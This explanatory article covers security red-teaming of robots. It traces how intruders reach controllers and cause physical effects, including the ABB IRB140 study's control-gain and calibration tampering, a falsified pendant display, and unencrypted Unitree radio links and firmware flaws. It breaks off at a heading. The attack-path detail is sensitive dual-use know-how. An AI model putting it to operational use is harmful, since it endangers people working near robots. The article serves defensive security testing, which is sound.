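# Red-teaming robots: testing how software attacks can lead to physical harm

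## What is a red-team exercise on a robot?

A red-team exercise on a robot is an authorised simulated attack in which testers pursue a stated goal, such as making an arm leave its permitted area. They look for a way into the robot's software or network, then try to use that access to cause a physical effect, for example by making the robot move dangerously, spoil a product or stop responding to its operator. Robots are cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and move things in the physical world, so a break-in can injure people nearby as well as expose data.

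Computer-security teams adopted red teaming in the 1990s, and US government agencies used it much more after the attacks of September 2001, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Red teaming of robots began late. The first framework for assessing a robot's security dates from 2017, when factories had already used robots for half a century.

### One command through a factory arm

One example of a robot system is an arm that works behind a gated fence, lifting rough metal castings off a conveyor and setting them in a milling machine. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, lists four main parts in such a system. The manipulator is the arm, with its joints and motors. The end-effector, here a gripper, is attached to the tip of the arm. The controller is the computer, or group of computers, that turns a task into signals for the motors. The teach pendant is the handheld panel a worker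 uses to program the arm.

When the operator presses start, a program in the controller works out a path for the gripper and the angle each joint should have at each instant. On many newer robots, those angles reach the program that runs the motors through middleware, software that passes messages between a robot's programs. The best-known example is ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System, which *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes as fast becoming an industry standard. Mayoral-Vilches helped to create ROS 2. Drive electronics then turn the signal into current, and the motor turns the joint. A motor is one kind of actuator, a part that turns a control signal into movement or force. An encoder on the joint measures its actual angle and sends the measurement back to the controller.

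That return path closes the control loop. If the target is 40 degrees and the encoder reads 38, the controller calculates an error of 2 degrees and drives the motor to reduce it. It then reads the encoder again and repeats the process, typically hundreds of times a second or more, until the error reaches zero. If the encoder read 10 degrees too low, the joint would settle 10 degrees past the target, and the controller would still calculate an error of zero.

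The safety functions around this loop are meant to keep people safe when something fails. They include an emergency stop, a speed limit, and a stop that triggers when the gate opens. They matter most when a programmer has to work inside the fence, within reach of the arm. The robot then runs in a manual mode, where OSHA's speed limit is 250 millimetres per second, slow enough for a person to get out of the way. The programmer also holds a three-position enabling switch, usually built into the pendant. Only the middle position allows movement, so the arm stops if the programmer either lets go of the switch or clenches it. Some safety functions, unlike a fence, can't be seen because they exist only as settings inside the controller. OSHA suggests checking these settings with a checksum, a short number computed from them that changes when any of them does.

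*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on learned AI models, divides these systems into four layers: sensors and actuators at the bottom, then the operating system and middleware, then the programs for perception and planning, and at the top the cloud services that deliver updates and collect data. According to the survey, failures rarely stay in the layer where they started, so a flaw in an update service may matter as much to a tester as one in the motor drive.

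### Four ways to test the same arm

The usual definition of a *red team exercise*, from the glossary of the US standards agency NIST, is a "simulated adversarial attempt to compromise organizational missions or business processes" under real-world conditions. An attack on a mission needs a goal, and the exercise tests the organisation's people as well as its machines.

For the milling arm, the goal might be to make the arm move faster than 250 millimetres per second in manual mode, starting from a computer in the plant's office. The testers would have to cross from the office network to the machines' network, get into the controller and find a way past the speed limit. That chain of steps, from first access to physical effect, is the attack path. The result also includes whether anyone at the plant notices. Because a successful attack would produce a real hazard, the team and the plant first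 agree on written rules of engagement, which state what the testers may touch, what they may do and when they must stop. NIST's security control on red teaming, as reproduced by The Aerospace Corporation, also ties the exercises to "applicable rules of engagement".

Mayoral-Vilches, who complains that people use "penetration test" for every kind of security assessment, defines it as an attempt to find as many vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes as time allows, and to exploit them to judge the risk. On the milling arm, a penetration test might find twenty flaws, such as an outdated operating system, a weak login and an open port on the cabinet, but it need not establish whether any of them can move the arm. A red team might reach its goal through one forgotten password and leave the other nineteen flaws undiscovered, so a plant that has had one kind of test should not assume it has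 had the other.

In a fault-injection test, engineers deliberately introduce an error, without breaking into the system, and watch how the robot responds. They might freeze the encoder's reading halfway through a lift, or delay the messages to the motor drive, and measure whether the arm stops and how long it takes. Feng and colleagues propose a similar test of how well a robot recovers, one that measures the success rate and running time of its fallback routines after an injected fault. These tests don't examine how the fault could come about, including whether an intruder could cause it.

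A conventional safety test confirms that the protections work as designed, for example that the arm stops when someone opens the gate or releases the enabling switch. OSHA wants employers to check stopping performance, the safety distances around the machine and the safety settings before first use and periodically afterwards. These checks are necessary, but an arm that passes all of them could have different settings the next day.

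Roboticists also use "red-teaming" to mean stress-testing a learned model, for example by giving odd instructions to a robot that takes commands in ordinary language. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) distinguishes this from red teaming in the security sense. It notes that staging real attacks on a security system is costly and complex, so it simulates an attacker trying to get past a team of patrol robots.

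### Bad luck and bad intent

Safety engineers have long dealt with random faults, systematic faults and human error. Random faults come from ageing, wear and electromagnetic radiation (*Assurance of System Safety*, 2019), and systematic faults come from mistakes in design or software. ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machine safety, limits the analysis to a machine's intended use and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which excludes sabotage. ISO's guidance on this gap, *Safety of machinery* (2018), explains that intentional violation is a criminal act and therefore outside the safety legislation that ISO 12100 supports.

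The safety analysis covers a technician who types the wrong speed into the controller by mistake, but not an intruder who types the same speed on purpose, even though the arm moves identically. ISO nevertheless advises manufacturers to consider such attacks, including raising speeds or forces to dangerous levels and erasing or falsifying error messages.

Engineers can't treat an attack as one more fault, because the odds of random failure don't apply to it. Suppose, for illustration, that the controller has a 1 in 100,000 chance of commanding a dangerous speed in any given hour, and that the safety function that should catch it has the same chance of being out of order. If the two fail independently, both fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours, which an engineer can reasonably call acceptable. An attacker who can reach both over one network can deliberately make them fail together,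 so that figure no longer holds. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) notes that safety designers often specify a tolerable set of uncertainties and build for the worst case within it, whereas attacks are planned, so defenders have to reason about the attacker's aims, incentives and abilities. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) states that every engineered system works only if its surroundings satisfy certain assumptions, and that in security those surroundings include attackers actively trying to break the assumptions.

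An attacker may also be able to choose when the robot moves. One of OSHA's accident examples involves a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume, and it struck the worker. The signal happened to come while the worker was within the robot's reach, but an intruder who could forge it could wait until someone was there.

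Safety and security are still connected. The *Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)* (2022) defines safety as protecting the surroundings from the robot and security as protecting the robot from its surroundings, but a robot that isn't secure can hardly guarantee safety. Feng and colleagues give the example of a laser scanner that misses an obstacle. A hostile laser pulse or an unlucky reflection can cause the same error and lead to the same collision. ANSI, the US standards institute, reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, adds cybersecurity requirements to the extent that they bear on robot safety.

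### What the attacker can reach, and what the tester knows

Every exercise begins with an assumption about where the attacker stands.

| Access | What the attacker has | Example on the milling arm |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | A connection from outside the site | The maker's online maintenance service |
| Local network | A device on the robot's own network | A laptop in a socket on the factory floor |
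| Radio range | A position close enough to send or jam wireless signals | A transmitter near a wireless pendant |
| Physical | Hands on the robot, its cabinet or its ports | A USB stick in the controller |
| Insider | A legitimate account, badge or job | A maintenance contractor with a login |

The levels overlap. *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Threats on Robotic Platforms*, an assessment of a mobile research robot named PeopleBot, considered attackers on the same network as the robot and its user, either insiders or outsiders who had cracked the Wi-Fi password. The researchers worked both in simulation and on the real machine, and they counted collisions with people among the possible consequences. Because the assessment started with the attacker already on the network, it provides much less evidence about how hard it is to get in than about what an intruder can do once there.

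Descriptions of attackers often combine skill with access. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) ranks attackers in three tiers: opportunists who work remotely with publicly known exploits, sophisticated attackers nearby who understand robot protocols, and state-style groups with access to the supply chain or firmware and detailed knowledge of the platform. The scheme is useful for planning, but it has no obvious place for a resentful technician with a key to the robot's cabinet, ten years' experience with the arm and no government backing.

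Physical access deserves more weight than it sometimes gets. In *Developing a security framework for robots*, Shyvakov (2017) examined a professional robot and found that an attacker could get in through the network connecting its internal parts. He reports that such networks mostly lack authentication and encryption, so someone who plugs into one can issue rogue commands. The need to touch the robot makes this attack less likely, but not impossible. His findings give reason to doubt ISO's guidance, which treats a machine as safe from cyberattack if it never connects to outside computers, even through other equipment.

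How much the testers know at the start is a separate choice. In a black-box test, they get only the arm and whatever they can discover about it. In a grey-box test, they have partial knowledge and might get the manuals and an ordinary operator's account. In a white-box test, they have full design documents, including source code, wiring diagrams and the safety configuration. Full documents save weeks of guesswork and usually lead to more findings. A black-box test gives a fairer picture of what an outsider could do in the same few weeks, though a real attacker may have a year, or may have bought the same model second-hand to take apart. A report that omits the testers' starting knowledge is hard to interpret, because failing to reach the controller after a month with the source code is stronger evidence of security than failing after three days without it.

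### From checklists to attacks

Shyvakov wrote his framework as a master's thesis at the University of Twente, with supervisors from the consultancy Deloitte. He argued that security testers were improvising on robots and that their results were hard to compare. He used published attacks, interviews and his own examination of a robot to draw up a list of components to check in four layers: physical, network, operating system and application. A robot receives one of four grades, from lowest to highest: "no security", "trivial defense", "perimeter defense" and "defense in depth". Failing one criterion is enough to lose a grade.

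In Shyvakov's small trial, two security professionals spent two hours testing a professional robot without the framework, with an engineer from the manufacturer available to answer questions. They tested two of the 12 components on Shyvakov's list, both networks, and named one more they would have liked to test. He concluded that the framework would have helped them be more complete. He may be right, but nobody in the trial used it, and he could not find enough participants for the comparison group he had planned. One tester's attempt to redirect the robot's data did lead him to improve the list by adding a check on the firewall.

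A year later, Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues (2018) rebuilt Shyvakov's scheme from a roboticist's point of view in *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)*. Shyvakov's university supervisor was one of the co-authors. They widened the operating-system layer to "firmware" to include middleware, and gave each criterion an objective, a rationale and a method. They disagreed with Shyvakov mainly about the internal network. He had assumed that ordinary users would not connect to it, and had accepted weaker monitoring there where hardware was limited. They wanted internal and external networks protected equally strictly. They also objected that he had withheld his results on real robots, and supplied public examples of their own. Both frameworks examine a robot part by part, which suits a penetration test. A red team could use them to find a way into the robot, but would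 still have to work out how to get from there to moving its arm.

Mayoral-Vilches's 2025 doctoral thesis approaches robot security from the attacker's side. By his account, the scientific work on robot security that began around 2016 was mostly defensive, and security tests remain largely absent from robotics, though they are widespread in office computing. Robots also stay in service for ten years or more and rarely receive patches, so attackers can exploit an old flaw for a long time. He hypothesizes that attacking such complicated machines first will protect them better than defensive work alone. He has a stake in the answer because part of his funding came from Alias Robotics, the security company behind the 2018 framework. He also expected most robots to be too complex to attack manually, and the last part of the thesis covers automated attacks, which use game theory to choose which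 part of a robot to attack and language models to guide the attack.

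## How does a software flaw become a dangerous movement?

In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues traced an attack from a robot's network connection to the path of its tool. The team, led by the Politecnico di Milano, took over the controller of an ordinary factory arm, then looked for ways to spoil its work, mislead its operator and damage the arm itself. They measured the loss of accuracy on the moving arm and produced a false display on the operator's pendant. They also prepared an attack meant to wreck the arm but did not run it.

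### An arm with two computers

The team used an IRB140, a six-jointed ABB arm that carries up to 6 kilograms and must work inside a cage. With the controller, cage, cabling, compressed-air piping and installation, the setup cost about $75,000. An attacker could practise for much less, because online marketplaces listed second-hand IRB140s with an older controller for $13,000 to $28,950. ABB also let anyone download a simulator that shares most of its code, and therefore most of its flaws, with the real controller.

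ABB's IRC5 controller, the cabinet that runs the robot arm, has separate computers for planning and motor control. The main computer reads the task program, plans the tool's path and calculates the joint angles. The axis computer runs each joint's control loop. The cabinet also contains a safety board, mostly relays and simple circuits that users can't reprogram. Wires connect this board to the emergency stop and the enabling switch on the pendant.

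An intruder arriving over the plant's network reaches only the main computer, but that is enough to affect the motors. The axis computer and the pendant both download their software from the main computer when they start, and neither checks for a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that would reveal tampering. The settings for the feedback loops also sit in a file on the main computer. In *Hacking Robots*, a 2018 talk, team member Zanero concluded that all the components "blindly trust the main computer". The attack path was therefore short, running from the network to the main computer, then to a settings file, and through the axis computer to the motor.

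### What the attacker starts with

The study models two kinds of attacker. A network attacker can exchange messages with the controller from inside the plant, over the internet, or through the router that some manufacturers supply for remote maintenance. A physical attacker is either an operator with the pendant or someone, such as a contractor, who can plug a device into an open port on the cabinet. Either may be good at working out what software does from its compiled code, but neither has inside knowledge. This assumption is realistic because the team learned most of what it needed from free technical documentation. The model excludes attackers who open the cabinet, although the lock, which is there to prevent electric shocks, can be opened with a screwdriver.

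Like the PeopleBot assessment, the model assumes that a network attacker can get in. As a rough check on exposure, the team searched two public indexes of internet-connected devices and found 28 robots from five manufacturers with an open file-transfer service. For ethical reasons, the team did not try to connect to them. That is very few compared with the 1.3 million industrial robots the industry's federation expected to be in use by 2018, but the search covered only one service and the largest makers.

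*Rogue Robots*, a white paper by the same team (Maggi, Quarta and colleagues), counted 83,673 industrial routers visible from the internet, more than 5,000 of which required no login. Some of these could give access to a robot, but Zanero concedes that nobody knows which. A robot controller can also be infected without a network connection. *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory* (Pogliani, Quarta and colleagues, 2019) reports malware on a KUKA controller that had antivirus software and no network connection. The malware had spread by USB stick and was designed to steal passwords for online games.

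### Three requirements and five ways to break them

To decide when an intrusion counts as an attack on the robot, Quarta and colleagues set three requirements:

- Accuracy means that the robot reads its sensors precisely and commands its motors correctly, so that its movements stay within an acceptable error.
- Safety means that operators get enough correct information to make safe decisions, and can trigger emergency procedures that work quickly.
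- Integrity means that the robot does not damage itself, even when someone gives it a badly written program. In computer security the word usually refers to unaltered data, but here it refers to the condition of the machine.

An attack is any violation of these requirements, or any physical damage, that someone causes through software. Stealing a production schedule from the controller is not an attack by this definition, although the team lists data theft among an attacker's possible goals. The definition lets a tester judge the physical effect separately from the flaw that made it possible.

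The study locates each attack on a standard model of a robot's control system. At the top, the task level holds the job the user specified, such as moving castings into a milling machine. The next two levels turn the job into paths and then exact trajectories, and the servo level at the bottom drives the motors. Alongside these levels, sensory processing modules interpret measurements, and knowledge models store facts about the arm and its surroundings, such as the weight of the part in the gripper.

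| Attack class | What the attacker changes | Where it acts | Requirements violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control loop | Settings that govern how the motors follow their targets | Servo level | Accuracy, safety, integrity |
| State shown to the operator | The mode or motor status on the display | Operator interface | Safety |
| Real state | The actual operating mode, or a stop function that runs in software | No single level; the examples work through the operator interface | Accuracy, safety, integrity |
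| Task program | The instructions for the job | Task level | Accuracy, safety, integrity |
| Calibration | Stored corrections for the joint sensors | Sensory processing and knowledge models | Accuracy, safety, integrity |

An intruder could change the task program by editing the position where the milling arm sets down each casting, and the arm would follow the new instruction exactly. A plant could catch this by comparing the program with a trusted copy. That comparison would miss an attack on the control loop or the calibration, because the arm would move wrongly while running the original program.

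The control-loop class covers several kinds of setting. Some determine how strongly a motor reacts to an error, and bad values can make a joint sluggish or make it swing past its target. Others shape the signal outside the feedback loop, where a change takes effect immediately and can amplify the arm's vibrations. The controller also uses the weight of the arm and its load to calculate the driving force, and Pogliani and colleagues explain that the arm misses its target if the weight is wrong. The class also includes safety limits, such as the speed limit in manual mode and the timing of the brakes. In the milling example, the red team's goal was to raise the manual speed limit. Quarta and colleagues describe this as an opportunity but do not report attempting it.

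Calibration compensates for known errors in the joint sensors. A unit on the arm stores the corrections and sends them to the controller at startup, and the controller then works from its own copy. An attacker who falsifies that copy can produce much the same effect as an encoder that reads 10 degrees too low, without touching the encoder. If the arm is at rest, the joint jumps or moves erratically when it next starts. If the arm is already moving, the result depends on whether the controller supervises speed and position. If it does, it will detect the unexpected movement and stop the arm. Stopping violates none of the three requirements, but an attacker can keep the robot out of service by repeating the attack.

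One attack on the robot's state falsifies the display, misleading an operator about a robot that is otherwise behaving normally. The other changes the real state, for example by switching the robot from manual to automatic mode while the operator is beside it. The IRC5 cabinet in the study has a keyed switch for changing modes, but on YuMi, an ABB robot designed to work next to people without a cage, the switch exists only in the pendant's software. Some manufacturers also run emergency stops in software or over a wireless link, where an intruder might block them.

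The team's two publications differ on which requirements an attack on the robot's real state violates. The academic paper lists all three, while Maggi and colleagues list only safety. Listing only safety fits the change of mode by itself, but listing all three makes sense if the attack includes whatever the attacker then makes the arm do.

### What one changed number does to a joint

The attack the team measured changed one number in a feedback loop, the proportional gain, which sets how strongly a joint corrects a given error. A simplified example with invented values shows why this matters.

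Suppose that a joint has to follow a target angle that moves steadily at v radians per second. The controller measures the error e, the target angle minus the actual angle, and commands a joint speed of K × e, where K is the gain. When the error is zero, the commanded speed is zero too, so the joint falls behind the moving target. As it falls behind, the error grows and the joint speeds up. The error changes at the rate

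de/dt = v − K × e

and stops growing when the joint moves as fast as the target, which happens when K × e = v. The joint then trails its target by a constant lag:

e = v / K

With v = 0.1 radians per second and K = 50 per second, the lag is 0.002 radians. A tool half a metre from the joint is then 1 millimetre behind. If an attacker halves K to 25, the lag doubles to 0.004 radians, or 2 millimetres at the tool.

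Northwestern University's *11.3. Motion Control with Velocity Inputs (Part 1 of 3)*, a robotics lesson that derives the same formula, explains that engineers can't remove the lag just by setting the gain, K, extremely high. Small errors would then produce large speeds and the joint might vibrate. Motors also have a maximum speed.

When the target stands still, the error shrinks to zero with either gain, though half as fast when K is halved. The sabotaged robot would therefore pass a test that sends the joint to a fixed angle and checks only where it ends up, so the tester has to measure the arm while it is moving.

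The lag also explains how a change to one joint can pull the tool off a straight path. In the illustration, a joint with K = 50 runs 1/50 of a second, or 20 milliseconds, behind its target at any steady speed. If every joint has this lag, the tool follows roughly the intended path, 20 milliseconds late. But moving the tool in a straight line usually requires several joints to turn in coordination, so if one of them runs 40 milliseconds late and the others 20, the tool leaves the line.

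The ABB arm uses PID control, a more elaborate method. It adds one term that builds up while an error persists, which counteracts the steady lag, and another that responds to how fast the error is changing. The formula e = v/K therefore can't predict the ABB arm's error, but it does show how a lower gain weakens the correction while the target keeps moving.

### Less than two millimetres

Quarta and colleagues halved the proportional gain of the arm's first joint, then ran a program that moved the tool horizontally in a straight line. The tool stayed within 2 millimetres of the path it took in a normal run. The similar figure in the illustration is a coincidence, since it comes from made-up values and a simpler controller.

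They recorded the positions through a debugging function of the main computer, which they had broken into. The attack had changed only the gain and had not falsified the arm's sensor readings, so the recorded positions were still usable. They also had the arm draw the line with a stylus on a tablet, which gave them a record from outside the controller. According to Maggi and colleagues, an operator standing next to the arm would not have noticed any difference in its movement.

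The academic paper states that an error of this size can destroy a workpiece, depending on the job, but the team did not machine any parts to test this. Two millimetres would ruin many welds and almost any precisely milled surface, but might not matter for an arm that drops castings into a bin. Pogliani and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which researchers sabotaged the 3D printing of a drone propeller. The hidden defect made the propeller wear out early, with catastrophic results for the drone's flight. That experiment involved a different machine and a different kind of defect, but it shows that a small defect can cause harm after the product has left the factory.

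This effect has the best evidence of the physical effects in the study because the team produced it on a real arm and compared it with normal operation. But the evidence comes from only one altered setting and one type of movement. The paper doesn't show how the error changes with speed, load or the choice of joint, and a plant would need this information to judge the risk to its own products.

### The false display

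For the attack on safety, the team rewrote the text in the pendant's software. The change took effect at the next restart, which an intruder could also trigger. The screen then showed the motors as off and the robot in manual mode, when the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode. An operator who relied on the screen might walk up to the arm, and the intruder could then load a program that moved it. The joystick would not stop the arm, because the robot ignores it in automatic mode, but the operator might already be within reach of the arm before discovering this.

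ABB disputed that this endangers people. In a reply that Maggi and colleagues added to the white paper on 18 May 2017, ABB said that the mode shown on the screen is "for information only". It said the safety system does not use the displayed mode, and that anyone who enters the guarded area in automatic mode triggers a protective stop whatever the screen shows. The researchers answered that some plants do not follow the safety standards, and that they had carried out their own attack on a non-compliant installation, but they did not specify what it lacked.

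ABB's point limits what the experiment can prove. The team showed that an intruder can make the screen show false information. To hurt someone, the intruder would also need a cell with a missing or disabled guard, or a way to defeat the protective stop. The team does not report a trial with a person approaching the arm or an attack on the safety board. Testers have to check for each robot whether the protective stop is independent of the computers that an intruder controls.

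The researchers cited a survey of robot users to support their claim about non-compliant plants. They contacted 50 specialists and 20 replied, 11 of whom had worked with robots only in academia. Of the 18 who answered a question about safety measures, 11 had customised them. This is weak evidence of non-compliance, because customising can mean either adding sensors that track people or removing a guard, and the published tallies include no question about whether respondents followed the standards.

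Of 17 respondents, 15 said the network controlling their robots had never had a security audit, and nine did not consider a cyberattack on robots a realistic threat. Five of 18 had controllers accessible from the internet. Quarta and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistical conclusions.

ABB's argument about guarded areas doesn't apply to YuMi, which has no cage. A false display or a silent change of mode could matter more with this robot, but the team did not have one to test. They read its pendant's software and found evidence suggesting that an intruder could change the mode. They did not show that the robot would then move dangerously, and robots of this type have other protections, such as limits on speed and force.

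### The test that nobody ran

The attack on integrity was meant to wreck the arm by driving its joints past their targets until it collapsed on itself and forced its motors beyond their structural limits. The team wrote settings files with false calibration values in a form that the controller would accept. They used a flaw in the main computer to install the files, but did not start the robot.

The team didn't carry out every attack, partly because some could have cost as much as the whole installation and the team had limited access to industrial robots. The researchers also had to follow safety rules and weren't authorised to run experiments whose outcome they couldn't forecast accurately. They therefore couldn't make the control loop severely unstable or run any test that depended on controller features they couldn't simulate. This restriction was sensible because nobody can choose the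 right physical precautions for a movement they can't predict.

The team relied on other evidence instead. The prepared files show that an intruder could get the false values into the controller, so the software part of the attack works. The team also read through the compiled code that supervises speed and position, and found only checks that someone in control of the main computer could easily bypass. Finally, a laboratory technician who normally operated the robot reviewed the files and confirmed that their effect would be destructive.

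This evidence makes serious damage plausible, but it is much weaker than a measurement. People who read compiled code by hand can miss a check, and the code doesn't show how well physical protections, such as mechanical end stops or current limits in the drive electronics, would work. The judgement came from a single expert, who knew how to operate the arm but had presumably never seen one destroyed this way. An expert could have predicted that halving a joint's gain would make the arm less accurate, but the team had to run the arm to learn that the error was under 2 millimetres. There is no comparable measurement for the destructive attack, so the joints might have hit each other at full speed, or a fuse might have blown and stopped the arm after a few degrees.

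In their introduction, Maggi and colleagues list physical damage to the robot and injuries to people among the things they demonstrated attackers can cause, but they demonstrated only the software stages and predicted the harm.

### What ABB repaired

The team reported its findings privately, and ABB (2016) published an advisory with software updates six months before the academic paper appeared. At that time ABB had no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws. The advisory covers most of the ways into the controller but does not mention two of the weaknesses that let an attacker with access cause physical effects.

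| Weakness | Access needed | What an intruder gains | Status in ABB's advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in the main computer's software | The robot's network | The ability to run any code on the main computer | Fixed |
| A maintenance function that accepts unintended commands | The robot's network and a low-level login | Control of the main computer | Fixed |
| A way around the login | The robot's network or its service port | Entry without a valid account | Still open on the service port in version 5 of the software |
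| A memory error in the pendant | The ability to send the pendant altered data | A pendant that fails to start or, according to ABB, runs the intruder's code | Fixed |
| Unsigned pendant software | Control of the main computer | A false display | Not listed |
| Weakly protected settings files | Access to the main computer's files | Altered control loops and calibration | Not listed |

Quarta and colleagues write in an appendix that ABB patched or mitigated everything in the paper, but they say in the main text that some problems are hard to solve without breaking the way the controller starts up. The advisory fits the main text better. The controller in the study could run only version 5 of ABB's software, so even after the update its service port would have stayed open to someone who could plug in a cable.

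ABB also defended storing users' passwords on the main computer in a file with hardly any protection. The company considered this to be by design, because the accounts were mainly meant to stop workers from making mistakes. Such accounts don't stop someone who deliberately reads the file.

The repairs made it harder to reach the main computer, but an intruder who found a new way in might still be able to alter the settings. Vulners' *CVE-2021-22279*, an entry in a database of known flaws, describes one new way in, a missing login in ABB's newer OmniCore controller that let an attacker read and change files through a service port. In May 2024, ABB issued another advisory, for both the IRC5 and OmniCore (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2024). NVD's *CVE-2024-1913 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, lists the possible effects as stopping the robot, making the controller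 inaccessible and running arbitrary code. The team's physical attacks in 2017 started from this kind of access. The same attacks might not work on OmniCore, though, because its settings files may be better protected.

### From one arm to others

Quarta and colleagues argue that their robot arm represents a large class of industrial robots. They looked at the product lines of ABB, COMAU, FANUC, KUKA and Yaskawa, and found similar components and overall design in all of them. They add that robots with the same architecture don't necessarily have the same flaws.

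Their follow-up study supports both points. Pogliani and colleagues examined the software of a controller from Universal Robots, which makes arms that work alongside people. The controller had none of ABB's specific flaws, but it accepted programs over the network without a login and ran all its software with root access, meaning full control of the operating system. The researchers combined these features with a management console inside the controller to gain root access themselves. Universal Robots kept the network feature because other companies' add-ons depend on it. The company advised customers to keep the robot on a secure network and let only trusted people near the controller, so security depended on keeping intruders off the network, as it did with the ABB arm.

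The team ran this second controller's software on a virtual machine with no arm attached, so the study adds evidence only about access. It does not show that halving a gain on a Universal Robots arm would shift the tool by 2 millimetres, or that the arm's force limits would fail to protect a person nearby.

The five attack classes carry over to other machines more easily than the flaws or the measurements do. Pogliani and colleagues apply them to any manufacturing machine with sensors, actuators and a control system, including 3D printers and computer-controlled milling machines. These machines all have a program, settings, calibration data, an operating mode and some kind of display, any of which an intruder might falsify. Testers can use the classes as a list of goals for red-teaming an unfamiliar robot, but they will have to find their own way into its software and measure the effects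 on that robot.

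## How do testers find a way into the control software?

Ethical hacking means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws. On a robot, testers usually start by listing the interfaces, which are all the ports, radios and online services through which a signal can reach the machine. They then study its software, probe its live connections and check whether they can exploit any suspected flaw. If they can, they have a foothold, the first part of a system that an attacker controls. Finally, they work out which motors they can reach from there.

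### From interfaces to motors

A factory arm may have only a few interfaces. For a Universal Robots controller, *Red Teaming ROS Industrial*, by Mayoral Vilches, Apellaniz Aparicio and colleagues, lists the teach pendant, a USB port in the pendant, an Ethernet port and the local network. Humanoids have many more. Three researchers from the security company Darknavy mapped the ways into Unitree's humanoids for a talk in December 2025. According to *Skynet Starter Kit*, the Chaos Computer Club's description of the talk, they covered hardware interfaces, short-range radio and internet channels. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, appears often in this research because its robots are easy to buy and fairly cheap, with the G1 humanoid costing about $20,000.

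Robots can have interfaces their owners don't know about. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found a mobile-phone modem in a robotic lawnmower. It gave the mower an internet connection separate from the owner's Wi-Fi, and the owner had no documented way to turn it off. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found an undisclosed service that could act as a backdoor on the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog. They confirmed the flaw on each other's robots but couldn't tell whether Unitree had put it there deliberately, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

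Testers sometimes have to open the robot's case. *Small Wonder* describes how Mayoral-Vilches, Glera-Picón and colleagues took industrial robots apart and reported 100 flaws over two years. Heise online's *39C3* reports that Unitree had removed the markings from the G1 robot's radio chip, so Darknavy's team used a software-controlled radio and some educated guessing to identify the protocol.

Testers next study the phone app and the firmware, which is the software stored on the robot itself. They often have only the compiled code and must reconstruct what it does. The app can be a good place to start because it has to contain the commands that the robot understands. The app for one window-cleaning robot contained the complete command format and the login details for a cloud service. The app for a powered exoskeleton, a frame with motors that help its wearer walk, listed 177 commands, some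 of which controlled the motors.

Manufacturers can make this work harder with encryption. Unitree protects the G1's configuration files with two layers of encryption. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) tried to remove both in an earlier paper also titled *Cybersecurity AI*. They broke the outer layer because Unitree used the same key on every robot, but they only partly solved the inner one. They still considered the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets, which contradicts their finding about the shared key.

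Firmware can also be a way in. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a weakness in the encryption of Unitree's updates that would let an outsider alter an update and have the robot accept it as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling in February 2026.

Testers must also examine the running robot to learn which services are active and who can send them messages. Middleware deserves particular attention because on some robots any device on the network can send messages without proving its identity. If the milling arm worked this way, a laptop on the factory floor could send joint angles that the motor program would treat as coming from the planner. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27509* records this kind of missing check in the middleware of Unitree's Go2 robot dog, which let an attacker on a neighbouring device run code.

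Radio links can have the same weakness. The G1's handheld remote control used no encryption, and Darknavy's team could take over other people's robots after finding a two-byte value by trial and error. Two bytes allow only 65,536 combinations, so a computer can try them all. The main check for cloud services is whether the server verifies that a user owns the robot. Testers need strict limits because the same server also handles strangers' robots.

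Testers who find a flaw by reading code still need to confirm that it can be exploited. They look for a harmless action that would prove this, such as restarting the robot or sending meaningless test data to an update service. This step often rules out suspected flaws, because another part of the program may block the attack or the vulnerable code may never run.

The last stage is to trace the path from the foothold to the actuators. That path was short on the ABB arm, but where ROS controls a factory arm, commands typically cross a network link from the computer running ROS to the robot's own controller. *Robot Motion Servers*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, relays a warning from the ROS-Industrial Consortium that this link is a potential way in unless the network is set up correctly. Testers therefore need to find out whether they can send commands over the link, and whether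 the controller checks commands before it moves the arm.

### An assembly line made of software

In 2020, the robot-security company Alias Robotics and its academic partners ran what they believed was the first public red-team exercise on any robot technology. They attacked an assembly line of six Universal Robots arms (Mayoral-Vilches, Pinzger and colleagues, *Can ROS be used securely in industry?*, 2020). The line ran on ROS, the predecessor of ROS 2, and on ROS-Industrial, a set of add-ons for factory robots. ROS came out of research laboratories, and its designers had not planned for attackers.

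The team's main goal was to control, block or disrupt the ROS computational graph, the network of programs that exchange messages to run the robots. The second goal was to do the same to the robots themselves. The team treated these as separate goals because a robot with its own good protection might reject harmful commands even after the network was compromised.

To choose a target, the team scanned the ROS-Industrial code for various brands with automated tools and found 128 possible bugs. Universal Robots had 20, the most of any manufacturer they named. Its driver was also the most popular, and the team considered the company slow to fix known flaws. These are sensible reasons for an attacker to choose Universal Robots, but they also mean the results may not be typical of factory robots.

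The team divided the line's network into five levels, from the office down to the machines, as industrial security guidelines recommend. Some of the Linux computers that sent commands to the robots had default settings, while others had extra protection based on published advice for ROS. Three of the six robot controllers ran the Robot Immune System, a commercial product from Alias Robotics that includes patches for known flaws, a firewall and software that learns normal traffic patterns. The other three were as the manufacturer supplied them. Two robots, one with the product and one without, operated independently of the ROS network.

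The rules excluded wireless connections, tricking employees, attacks on the core of the operating system and physical damage by insiders.

#### Four attacks

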